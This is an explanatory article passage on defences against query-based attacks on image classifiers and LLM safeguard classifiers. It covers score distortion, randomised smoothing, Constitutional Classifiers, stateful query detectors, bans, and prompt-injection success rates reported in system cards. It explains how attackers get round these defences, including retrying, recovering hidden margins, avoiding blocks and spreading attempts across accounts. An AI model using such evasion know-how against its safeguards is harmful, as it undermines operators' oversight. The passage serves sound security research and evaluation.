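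Noise alone lowered accuracy by two or three points, and Square Attack still succeeded on about nine pictures in ten. Noise helped more on adversarially trained networks, which also tolerate stronger noise.

Noise can help a persistent attacker. A noisy classifier might misclassify a picture near the decision boundary once in 50 attempts, so the attacker can resend the same picture until it is misclassified. The operator can prevent this by computing the noise from the input, so that identical pictures get identical noise. But the attacker can then get different noise by changing one pixel by a single brightness step.

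### Scores that mislead a search

An operator can also distort the scores systematically. A defence from 2022 called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) divides the margin into intervals and reverses its direction within each one. With intervals of length 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who reduces the true margin therefore sees the reported margin rise. The top class stays the same, so ordinary accuracy doesn't change.

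The attacker can defeat this version by looking for higher margins instead of lower ones. A later version uses a curve that rises in some places and falls in others, but Fu and colleagues weakened it by switching direction whenever the search stalled.

Their own method, Dashed Line Defense, tries to mislead the attacker in both directions. With their settings, a true margin $L$ between 0 and 6 appears as one of two values:

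$$\text{upper: } 1.8 + 0.7L \qquad\qquad \text{lower: } 1.8 - 0.3L$$

The defence cuts the interval into stripes 0.12 wide and uses the upper and lower formulas in alternate stripes. (These are raw scores, before the network converts them to probabilities.)

| True margin | Displayed margin |
|---|---|
| 3.9 | 4.53 |
| 3.8 | 0.66 |
| 3.7 | 4.39 |
| 2.0 | 3.20 |
| 0.4 | 1.68 |

An attacker who lowers the true margin from 3.9 to 3.8 sees a very large drop in the reported margin and keeps the change. Any further reduction then looks like an increase, unless a single change takes the true margin below zero. If the attacker starts seeking higher reported values instead, they may accept a true margin of 3.7, which appears as 4.39. From there, lower true margins appear lower, so the attacker rejects them.

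Fu and colleagues tested the defences on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the networks classified correctly, using Square Attack with 2,500 queries and an ε of 0.05. They also tried three adapted versions of the attack, which reverse direction or sometimes accept an apparently worse picture. The table shows accuracy for one of the networks, WideResNet-50.

| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Worst of the four attacks |
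|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Random noise | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, reversed | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, wavy | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

Random noise looks like a much stronger defence here than in the tests by Qin and colleagues, but the networks differ and these attackers had only a quarter as many queries.

The most effective attack on Dashed Line Defense was simulated annealing, which accepts worse pictures often at first and less often later. It is slow, and left even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy. The defence made the fast attack much less effective but added less than three percentage points of accuracy against the slow one. With more queries, the slow attack might reduce accuracy considerably further.

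An attacker who knows the settings can also recover the true margin from the displayed one, a more basic weakness that these tests don't cover. Displayed margins above 1.8 always come from the upper formula and those below 1.8 from the lower one, so an attacker who sees 0.66 can calculate the true margin as (1.8 − 0.66)/0.3 = 3.8. An operator can keep the settings secret, but an attacker could probably estimate them by changing a picture gradually and plotting the answers.

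Fu and colleagues rejected a version that chooses between the formulas at random, because an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared. When the two values are equally likely, this takes three queries on average, not the five they give, because the first query shows one value and the other takes two more on average.

### Gradient Confusion

The Gradient Confusion Defense of Javeri and colleagues fits the distortion of the scores to each picture. Because the operator has the model, they can compute the direction in which the true margin changes fastest. They then use optimisation to find scores that would point an attacker's search in a different direction, while keeping the same top class and limiting the total change in the probabilities.

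The researchers tested the defence against four families of attack, with 1,000 queries per picture. It did not reduce ordinary accuracy. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Network | Attack | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | Bandit, ℓ2 | 82.68% | 0.94% |
| | Square Attack, ℓ2 | 87.76% | 4.15% |
| | SignAttack, ℓ∞ | 98.97% | 14.53% |
| | BruSLeAttack, few pixels | 79.78% | 38.59% |
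| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 97.90% | 33.83% |

Bandit estimates gradients and reuses earlier estimates, while the other three attacks search directly for changes that lower the margin.

Javeri and colleagues also tried two adapted versions of Square Attack on the ViT-B/16 network. One averaged ten answers per picture and succeeded on 24.04% of pictures. The other periodically reversed direction and succeeded on 30.12%, which they report as the worst case. Both were weaker than the ordinary attack, which had succeeded on 33.83%, apparently with the same budget. Averaging wastes queries here because this defence gives the same answer every time.

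The reason the defence works so well is less clear. On ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the direction estimated from the altered scores differed from the undefended direction by only 25 to 28 degrees on average. According to the researchers' theorem, that angle would make an attacker misjudge about 15% of very small random steps. This should slow a search but probably wouldn't stop it, so something else may contribute to the defence's success.

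The defence adds about 15% to the computing time per answer and makes the scores less reliable. On ImageNet, the total change in the probabilities averaged 0.58, enough to lower a reported confidence from 90% to 61%. This average exceeded the intended limit of 0.5, presumably because the program rescales the scores after the optimisation.

Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion leave the labels unchanged, so an attacker can ignore the scores and use a label-only search. They also do not stop an attack prepared on a substitute model. At best, reshaping the scores protects a classifier about as well as hiding them, while still giving users a rough indication of confidence.

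### Randomised smoothing

Some defences can guarantee an answer against every perturbation up to a certain size. In randomised smoothing, the operator makes many noisy copies of a picture, classifies each one with an ordinary network and returns the majority vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an ℓ2 norm below $R$ can alter the vote, where

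$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that the classifier assigns a noisy copy to the winning class and to the runner-up. If σ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 99% and 1%, $R$ is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

The proof considers the worst possible network. When an attacker moves the picture by a distance $r$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The vote falls fastest if all the network's errors lie in the direction of the move, behind a flat boundary. With two classes, the winning class's share is then

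$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, this share falls from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.5 and reaches 50% at 1.16. Any other network with the same starting probabilities keeps at least that share of the votes at each distance. Ford and colleagues used the same flat-boundary formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Here it gives a guarantee, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

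There is no adversarial example to find within this radius, so extra queries and full knowledge of the network don't help the attacker. Cohen and colleagues obtained the results below on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that are classified correctly and whose classification is guaranteed not to change within the stated radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
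|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. A change with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 can alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps each. The ℓ∞ attacks with an ε of 0.05 can alter all 150,528 values of a picture, which gives an ℓ2 norm of up to 19.4. More noise increases the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise, so ordinary accuracy falls. The guarantee doesn't extend to rotations or other changes that are large in the ℓ2 norm.

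The operator can't calculate the vote exactly and has to estimate it from a sample. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), certifying a picture takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, with a chance, usually below 0.1%, of certifying a vulnerable picture by mistake. Each extra sample adds less to the certified radius. If σ is 0.5 and all the copies agree, 1,000 copies give a certified radius of 1.23 at 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 give 1.91. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method that is nearly ten times faster.

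Sampling also lets an attacker succeed by retrying. Suppose the correct label would win an exact vote on an altered picture by 52% to 48%. A sample of 1,000 copies would give the wrong majority about one time in ten, so an attacker could resend the picture until that happened. To prevent this, the operator has to withhold an answer when the vote is close, or use many more copies.

### Layered safeguard classifiers

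Anthropic protects its language models with classifiers trained on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Some attacks got through because the input and the output each looked harmless on their own.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate request and reply classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the request while the model is still writing. This took more compute, so the paper added a lightweight first stage that decides which exchanges need a closer look.

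The first stage of the final system is a *probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that the language model already computes while it writes. On an open 27-billion-parameter model, such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per piece of text, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

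Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They paid people to look for jailbreaks and counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Design | Computing cost, oldest design = 100 | Real traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
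| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original safeguards added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and the new ones add about 1%. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new safeguards refused one request in 2,000. That figure includes correct refusals, so the false-refusal rate may be lower.

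Anthropic compares this 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the original system, a fall of 87%. But the version of the old design in the table refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement doesn't come from the probe or the two stages.

The evidence on security is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. If the final system had the same rate of high-risk jailbreaks as the oldest design, testers would have found between three and four in 198,000 attempts on average. Even if the attempts were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

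In this design, the larger classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so it can't catch harmful ones that the probe misses. If the probe escalated 99% of harmful exchanges and the larger classifier blocked 99% of those, the system would block about 98%. The operator therefore sets the probe's threshold low and relies on the second stage to avoid false refusals. Combining the two scores improves detection because the classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

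The safeguards can also make a successful jailbreak less useful. Two of the disguises that attackers used against the oldest design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The loss varied a lot, so an attacker may find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

### Lower odds, slower searches and guarantees

A safeguard classifier mainly lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds, so an attacker who keeps retrying needs more attempts but can still succeed. Noise and misleading scores slow a guided search but leave most of the adversarial examples in place.

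Randomised smoothing rules out successful attacks, but only for inputs it can certify and changes within the certified radius. A similar guarantee for a safeguard classifier is hard even to state, because there is no natural measure of distance between two wordings of a request. Operators of language models therefore rely on keeping each attempt's chance of success low, and how well this protects them depends on how many attempts they allow before banning an account.

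## Defences that detect and limit repeated attempts

A classifier keeps no record of past queries, so it gives the same answer for an image whether it is an attacker's first query or their ten-thousandth. To ban an account, an operator therefore needs a separate record of what the account has done.

To estimate a direction, an attacker using HopSkipJump might send 100 copies of one picture, each with a different faint speckle. Each copy looks like an ordinary photograph, but the set is suspicious because honest users rarely send 100 near-copies of the same photograph. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) point out that recognising adversarial inputs one at a time has proved difficult. They propose detecting the series of similar queries that an attacker sends while searching for one.

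### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Their detector works in four steps:

1. **Fingerprint.** A small neural network turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers. Its training teaches it to give similar lists to a picture and a slightly rotated or brightened copy, and different lists to different pictures.
2. **Compare.** The detector finds the 50 earlier queries from the same account with the most similar lists, and averages their distances from the new one.
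3. **Flag.** If the average is below a threshold, the detector reports a search in progress.
4. **Respond.** The operator cancels the account and deletes its stored queries.

The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if someone sent them all in random order. They ran two targeted, label-only attacks. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries per picture on average and set off the detector 288 times. A label-only version of NES took 325,200 queries and set it off 6,377 times. Both attacks set off the detector once every 51 queries, the shortest interval possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries.

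The attacks still succeeded on every picture, because an attacker can continue from a new account with everything learned so far. The defence increases the number of accounts needed for one altered picture to 288. When the researchers made the queries look less alike, their best attack needed 97 accounts and succeeded on 76% of pictures.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compare each query with those from all accounts, so changing accounts doesn't help the attacker. This requires a much faster comparison. Checking one ImageNet picture against a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes on their server. Their detector uses short codes instead:

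1. Round every pixel value down to a multiple of 50, so that 120 and 122 both become 100.
2. Take every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for ImageNet) and put it through a hash function, which turns it into a code that changes completely if any value in the run changes. A secret random number, mixed in beforehand, prevents an attacker from computing the codes.
3. Sort the codes and keep the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint.
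4. Flag the query if more than 25 of its codes match those of any one stored query.

If an attacker raises or lowers every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by one brightness step, about one value in 50 is quantized to a different multiple of 50, assuming the values are spread evenly. A run of 20 quantized values then has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of staying the same, so about 33 of the 50 codes still match and the detector flags the altered copy.

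Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets. It detected four of the attacks after two to seven queries on average. It took 19 to 48 queries to detect the Boundary Attack, which starts with larger changes to the image. When the operator rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. When the detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner replaced Blacklight, 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on the method. That comparison is somewhat unfair because their detector was designed for cancelling accounts, not for rejecting queries. It needs 51 queries to react and then starts again, so it can flag at most 2% of an attacker's queries.

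Defences that check only for similar queries also flag innocent users. Blacklight, for example, flags successive frames from a security camera because they are nearly identical. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026) therefore adds a second check. Its framework groups similar queries, then examines the classifier's scores for each group in order of arrival. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift, while scores for camera frames should vary without a pattern. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the framework applies a standard statistical test for drift. The operator always has the scores, even if users see only labels.

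The framework identified attack sequences within an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, across five attacks. This may be too slow on ImageNet, where Square Attack fooled Inception-v3 on half of the pictures within 31 queries. The timing is better on CIFAR-10, where Square Attack needed a median of 67 queries.

| Detector | Compares a query with | Average queries before detection | False positives | Storage |
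|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Carlini and Wagner | The same account's queries | 51 | 0.1% of queries | 5.5 GB for 10.8 million queries |
| Blacklight | All accounts' queries | 2–7 (Boundary Attack: 19–48) | Under 0.1% of queries | About 2 GB for 1 million queries |
| Two-phase framework, 2026 | All queries in the stream | 20 (CIFAR-10), 45 (ImageNet) | 0 of 300 honest sequences | Up to 25 MB for streams of about 30,000 queries |

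These storage costs are not a serious obstacle. Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimated that storing the 5.5 GB would cost 14 cents a month at 2019 prices.

The false-positive figures are harder to compare. None of the 300 honest sequences in the last row, each 50 queries long, caused a false alarm, which is impressive because 200 of them consisted of near-duplicates. By the rule of three, though, the true rate could be as high as 1% of such sequences. The paper also reports a "false positive rate" of 6% on ImageNet, but defines it as the share of flagged queries that were honest. That share depends on how many attack queries are in the stream, so it can't be compared with the 0.1% in the other rows.

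### Catching varied queries without flagging honest users

According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), attacks adapted to stateful detection can defeat four early detectors, including Blacklight and the one by Chen, Carlini and Wagner. The first phase of the 2026 framework resisted two such attacks for up to 50,000 queries in its designers' own tests. Those tests used only 20 pictures from each dataset, and 20 failures in 20 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to 14%.

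An operator can catch more varied queries by loosening the detector's definition of "similar", but the detector will then flag more honest users. If an attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, the noisy copies typically lie β√3,072, or about 55β, from the original. That distance is 0.55 when β is 0.01 and 2.8 when β is 0.05. A detector that catches the noisier copies by distance will also flag any two honest pictures less than 2.8 apart.

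Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a general limit of this kind. If α is the chance that the detector wrongly matches two honest pictures, then

$$\text{detection rate} \;\le\; P\left(\|\delta\|_2 \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

Here δ is the attacker's random change and $M$ is the average distance between two ordinary pictures. $K_U$ and $K_L$ are the largest and smallest factors by which the fingerprint scales distances. More noise makes δ longer and lowers the limit, while accepting more false matches raises it.

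The limit is loose, though. Raising α from 0.1% to 10% increases the distance on the right by only 11%, and an operator could never accept an α of 10%. The experiments are more informative. Hooda and colleagues tested the fingerprints used by two detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, on samples of up to a million honest pictures. At every noise level, catching more attack queries meant flagging more honest ones, and more noise made this trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both detectors did badly once β exceeded 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps. *AdvQDet* (2024), which proposes a later detector, also describes the trade-off in existing detectors as poor.

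Attackers can add noise to their queries to hide a search, but the noise also makes the search's measurements less reliable. When Li and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every query, none of their five attacks succeeded.

The chance of a false match also grows with the number of stored queries. If two harmless pictures have a one-in-ten-billion chance of a false match, a new picture compared with ten million stored ones has a 0.1% chance of matching at least one. An operator who compares queries across all accounts therefore needs a much stricter fingerprint than one who checks each account separately. Li and colleagues measured their false-positive rate on test sets of 10,000 to 50,000 pictures, far fewer than a large service receives in a day. Those sets also contain few repeats. On a real service, thousands of people may upload the same popular picture, and Blacklight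 would flag every copy after the first. The operator could probably return its stored answer for exact repeats, since an attacker learns nothing new from them.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds low, but a service with ten million honest queries a day would get

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10{,}000$$

false alarms every day. If attackers also sent 1,000 queries a day and the detector caught them all, only one alarm in 11 would be genuine. At five minutes per alarm, checking them would take more than 800 hours of work a day.

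Banning accounts automatically at the first alarm would be worse. A user who sends ten queries a day has a 1% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day, and so would have a 63% chance of being wrongly banned within 100 days.

Waiting for a second alarm on the same day before acting greatly reduces the number of honest users who are wrongly flagged. If false alarms are independent, about 45 in a million users who make ten queries in a day would set off two. An attacker whose queries nearly all set off the detector gets a second alarm almost immediately. But false alarms are not independent, because someone who uploads 30 shots of the same sunset can cause a series of them.

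Li and colleagues prefer rejecting flagged queries to banning the account. An honest user then loses one answer to a false alarm, although sending the same picture again would cause another false alarm. Rejection stops an attacker's search only if the detector catches nearly all of its queries, whereas a ban can work if the detector catches a few, provided new accounts are expensive.

### Why blocked queries cost more than accepted ones

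Many operators already keep a simpler record, which is how often each account sends something the classifier blocks. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that researchers should measure attacks against this record. An accepted photograph on a social network costs its sender almost nothing, whereas a blocked one may lead to a slower service, a suspension or a ban. They write the attacker's cost as

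$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{blocked}}\,c_{\text{blocked}}$$

where each $Q$ is a number of queries, $c_0$ is the basic cost of a query and $c_{\text{blocked}}$ is the extra cost of a blocked one.

Most label-only attacks were designed to keep the total number of queries low. Their binary searches take few queries, but about half of those are blocked. An attacker who wants to avoid blocks can start from the accepted side and move towards the boundary in small steps until one query is blocked. A compromise is to take large steps until the first block, then go back one step and continue in small ones. The table compares these methods for locating the boundary among 1,024 possible positions.

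| Method | Total queries | Blocked queries |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | About 5 |
| Large steps, then small ones | Up to 64 | 2 |
| Small steps only | Up to 1,024 | 1 |

All three methods give the attacker the same 10 bits of information. Small steps give all 10 bits for one block, while binary search gives about 2 bits per block. HopSkipJump's random comparisons at the boundary also give about 2 bits per block, and there is no obvious way to improve on that.

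This favours OPT, an early attack that uses nearly all its queries to measure distances to the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced its binary searches with small steps and ran it against an ImageNet ResNet-50, treating the original label as "blocked". They counted the queries each attack needed to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10. The total for the adapted version is calculated from the ratios they report.

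| Attack | Total queries | Blocked queries |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| OPT, adapted to avoid blocks | About 1.7 million | 686 |

The three original attacks rank in the same order by total queries and by blocked queries. The adapted version makes by far the most queries in total but has the fewest blocked. It is better overall than HopSkipJump only if one block is worse for the attacker than about 6,300 accepted queries. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a block is as bad as 1,000 to 10,000 accepted queries, so either attack could be better. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises block-avoiding attacks for neglecting accepted queries, which can run to millions for every hundred blocks.

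With an ℓ∞ budget, avoiding blocks takes far fewer extra queries. On a commercial detector of sexual images, the standard version of RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were blocked. An adapted version needed 311, of which 79 were blocked. The changes to the images were large and visible, at 32 brightness steps out of 255. In 2023, Meta's rule was to restrict an account for a day after seven violations. Under a rule like that, the adapted attack would use up about 12 accounts per picture and the standard one about 25.

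*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred blocked queries are enough to alert an operator. Stateful detection, which Debenedetti and colleagues did not include in their measurements, makes the attack harder still. An attacker who approaches the boundary in a thousand tiny steps has few queries blocked but sends a thousand near-copies of one picture, the pattern stateful detectors are designed to catch.

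### What a ban adds to the price

For unguided retries, the effect of a ban is easy to calculate. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$ and the operator bans an account after five failures. The chance that an account succeeds before its ban is

$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005$$

so the attacker needs about 200 accounts on average. The table gives the average for other values.

| Chance per attempt | Ban after 1 failure | Ban after 5 failures | Ban after 50 failures |
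|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 accounts | 20 | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 200 | 21 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

The attacker still needs an average of 1,000 attempts with the ban in place, which cost $1 in total at a tenth of a cent each. If an account costs $5 to set up, the 200 accounts cost $1,000, so almost all of the attacker's spending goes on accounts.

A strong classifier and a strict ban multiply each other's effect. In Gray Swan's contest, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about 0.5% of the time, so an attacker banned after five failures would need about 40 accounts per success. Testers of Anthropic's newest safeguard classifiers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, a rate at which an attacker would need about 40,000 accounts under the same ban. These figures are rough because skilled testers learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent. The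 low running cost of the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack excludes the expense of extra accounts, because its accounts were exempt from bans.

Strict bans can remove honest users as well as attackers. Anthropic's new safeguards refused one request in 2,000 during their trial on real traffic. If all those refusals were mistakes, an honest customer would collect about five in 10,000 requests, and a permanent ban after five refusals would eventually remove the heaviest users. The operator can avoid this by counting only failures from the past day, for example, but an attacker can then stop at four failures per account per day. With 50 accounts, the 1,000 attempts would take five days and lead to no bans.

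### Rate limits, identity checks and patches

A rate limit has a similar weakness, because operators set it high enough for their busiest honest customers. In 2019, Google Cloud Vision allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, according to Chen, Carlini and Wagner, so a search of 10,000 queries would have taken less than six minutes. With a limit of 100 queries a day, the original Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would take 33 years, but for many pictures, Square Attack could still fool the classifier on the first day. An attacker with 100 accounts also gets 100 times the allowance.

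How well bans and rate limits work depends on how hard it is to open another account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest requiring a valid credit card, a phone number or a fee. These requirements inconvenience honest customers, and an attacker may get round them by buying other people's accounts. Li and colleagues cite studies showing that online attackers commonly control many accounts, so they assume that no ban will stop a determined attacker.

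An operator who compares queries across accounts can make extra accounts less useful. If 200 accounts send near-copies of one picture, the operator can link them through the pictures' fingerprints and ban them all at once. Blacklight clears its records periodically, for example once a day, so a patient attacker could stop after each rejection and wait for the next reset. In a simulation on CIFAR-10, even the fastest attack would have needed 1,092 resets, or about three years if resets were daily. Keeping records longer makes waiting less effective, but the operator then holds information about customers' queries for longer. Storing fingerprints instead of the pictures themselves reduces the privacy risk.

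Similar methods can slow an attacker who is trying to train a copy of the classifier. Hooda and colleagues report that a detector called SEAT forced such attackers to use as many as 65 accounts to steal one model.

Rapid patching limits what an attacker gains after a success. A jailbreak that costs $200 to find would cost 20 cents per use if it worked 1,000 times before the operator fixed the weakness, but $20 per use if it worked only ten times. The operator first has to learn about the jailbreak, which is difficult because the classifier accepted the query. Once someone reports a harmful picture that got through, the operator can use stored fingerprints to find earlier near-copies and the accounts that sent them. But a patch that blocks only the exact published version of a jailbreak leaves variations available, such as those FAR.AI used in its tests.

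These detectors are designed for pictures, and Li and colleagues left language to future work. Two requests can have the same meaning without sharing any phrase, so codes like Blacklight's would miss many rewordings. An operator could compare meanings instead, but this could flag the many honest people who ask about the same subjects. Counting blocked requests per account doesn't require comparing them, and it works whether the attacker is searching or retrying.

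### Searches that the operator never sees

All of these defences require queries to pass through the operator's service. If the classifier runs on the attacker's computer, as an open model or an offline malware scanner can, the attacker can query it millions of times without leaving a record. The same is true if the attacker has the device that runs the classifier, such as the phone authentication and self-driving systems that Debenedetti and colleagues mention. The hardware may hide the model's parameters, but the owner can still observe its decisions.

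An attacker can also search on a substitute model and send the deployed classifier only the finished input. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that their detector can't catch such an attack, because there is no sequence of queries to detect. They propose combining the detector with adversarial training on examples made from several other networks. On CIFAR-10, this training reduced the error rate on pictures transferred with the fast gradient sign method from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on unaltered pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%. The network then misclassified transferred pictures no more often than unaltered ones.

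An attacker who will accept any mistake doesn't need to alter an input and can send unrelated pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. With a network that is 92% accurate, this takes about 13 pictures on average. The pictures don't need to resemble each other, so a detector that looks for near-copies won't catch the attack.

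## Why safety evaluations often leave out repeated attempts

In practice, bans, rate limits and detectors determine how many attempts an attacker gets, but in a safety evaluation the tester chooses the number. Published tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent now often report success rates for repeated attempts. Tests of whether a model refuses a harmful request mostly report a single rate, based on one reply per request or an average over several. The common complaint that testers allow only one attempt is therefore only partly right.

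### What benchmarks and system cards report

A traditional benchmark sends every model the same list of prompts and counts the bad replies. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, which the company retired in January 2025, ranked models by the number of violations in their replies to 1,000 human-written prompts. Scale AI's *Fortress* has more than 1,000 expert-written prompts, and each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart so that readers can see whether a model gets a low risk score by refusing everything. Neither ranking shows how a model would respond if someone sent the same request again.

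Developers publish their own tests in *system cards*, long documents that accompany new models. In widely quoted figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. These figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark in which agents use software tools, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports, though VentureBeat presents them as results for coding. The benchmark tests *prompt injection*, the technique behind agent hijacking, with attacks that had already worked on several models.

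The coding test used an automated attacker that learns from earlier answers. Both this test and a similar one in which the agent operated a computer gave much lower rates. "Extended thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Prompt-injection test of Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, known strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | not reported |
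| Coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | not reported | not reported | 10.0% |
| Coding, standard | 0.7% | not reported | not reported | 17.5% |
| Computer use, extended thinking | 0.0% | not reported | not reported | 0.0% |
| Computer use, standard | 0.71% | not reported | not reported | 28.6% |
| Computer use, standard, with extra safeguards | 0.32% | not reported | not reported | 14.3% |

The rest of the first row can't be calculated from the 4.7% alone. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, whatever the goal, attackers would have succeeded on 38% of goals within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The 38% is close to the actual figure, but the 99% is far too high, presumably because some goals were much harder than others.

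The zeros for computer use are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic probably used only 14 scenarios. Every 200-attempt rate in that test, including those for an older model, is a multiple of one fourteenth. No successes in 14 scenarios is consistent with a true rate of up to 19% across similar scenarios. The small sample would also explain why attackers breached the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 in more scenarios with the extra safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%), since the difference is only one scenario.

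Anthropic reported repetition differently in its tests of direct misuse. Opus 4.5 refused all of 150 malicious coding requests and 88.39% of 112 harmful computer tasks, percentages consistent with one attempt at each. For Claude Code, its coding tool, Anthropic ran 49 malicious prompts ten times each and reported that the model refused 77.8% of the time. Anthropic had the data to calculate ASR@10, the share of prompts on which at least one of ten attempts succeeds, but published only the average. About 109 of the 490 replies were not refusals. An attacker with ten attempts would succeed on 22% of the prompts if those replies all came from 11 prompts, and on every prompt if they were spread over all 49. With two standard added instructions, the refusal rate rose to 97.35%, which leaves 13 non-refusals and a possible ASR@10 of 4% to 27%.

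Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives a prompt-injection success rate of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). On the same benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, the true rate is therefore below about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. Gray Swan's public tracker, launched in December 2026, also counts successes within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open Nvidia model.

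OpenAI seems to report repeated attempts less often than Anthropic. VentureBeat describes the attack tests in OpenAI's cards for its older reasoning models as single-attempt, and says in a later comparison that OpenAI's card has no figures for how its defences weaken under sustained attack. VentureBeat got the coding figures wrong, so these claims call for some caution. Google's Rohin Shah told WIRED that the company does "extensive red teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to break its own models, but that statement doesn't include attempt counts. What companies publish may also be a poor guide to what they test. Gray Swan (2026), which sells private evaluations to AI developers, says that much of the developers' data stays private.

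### Why one attempt is the default

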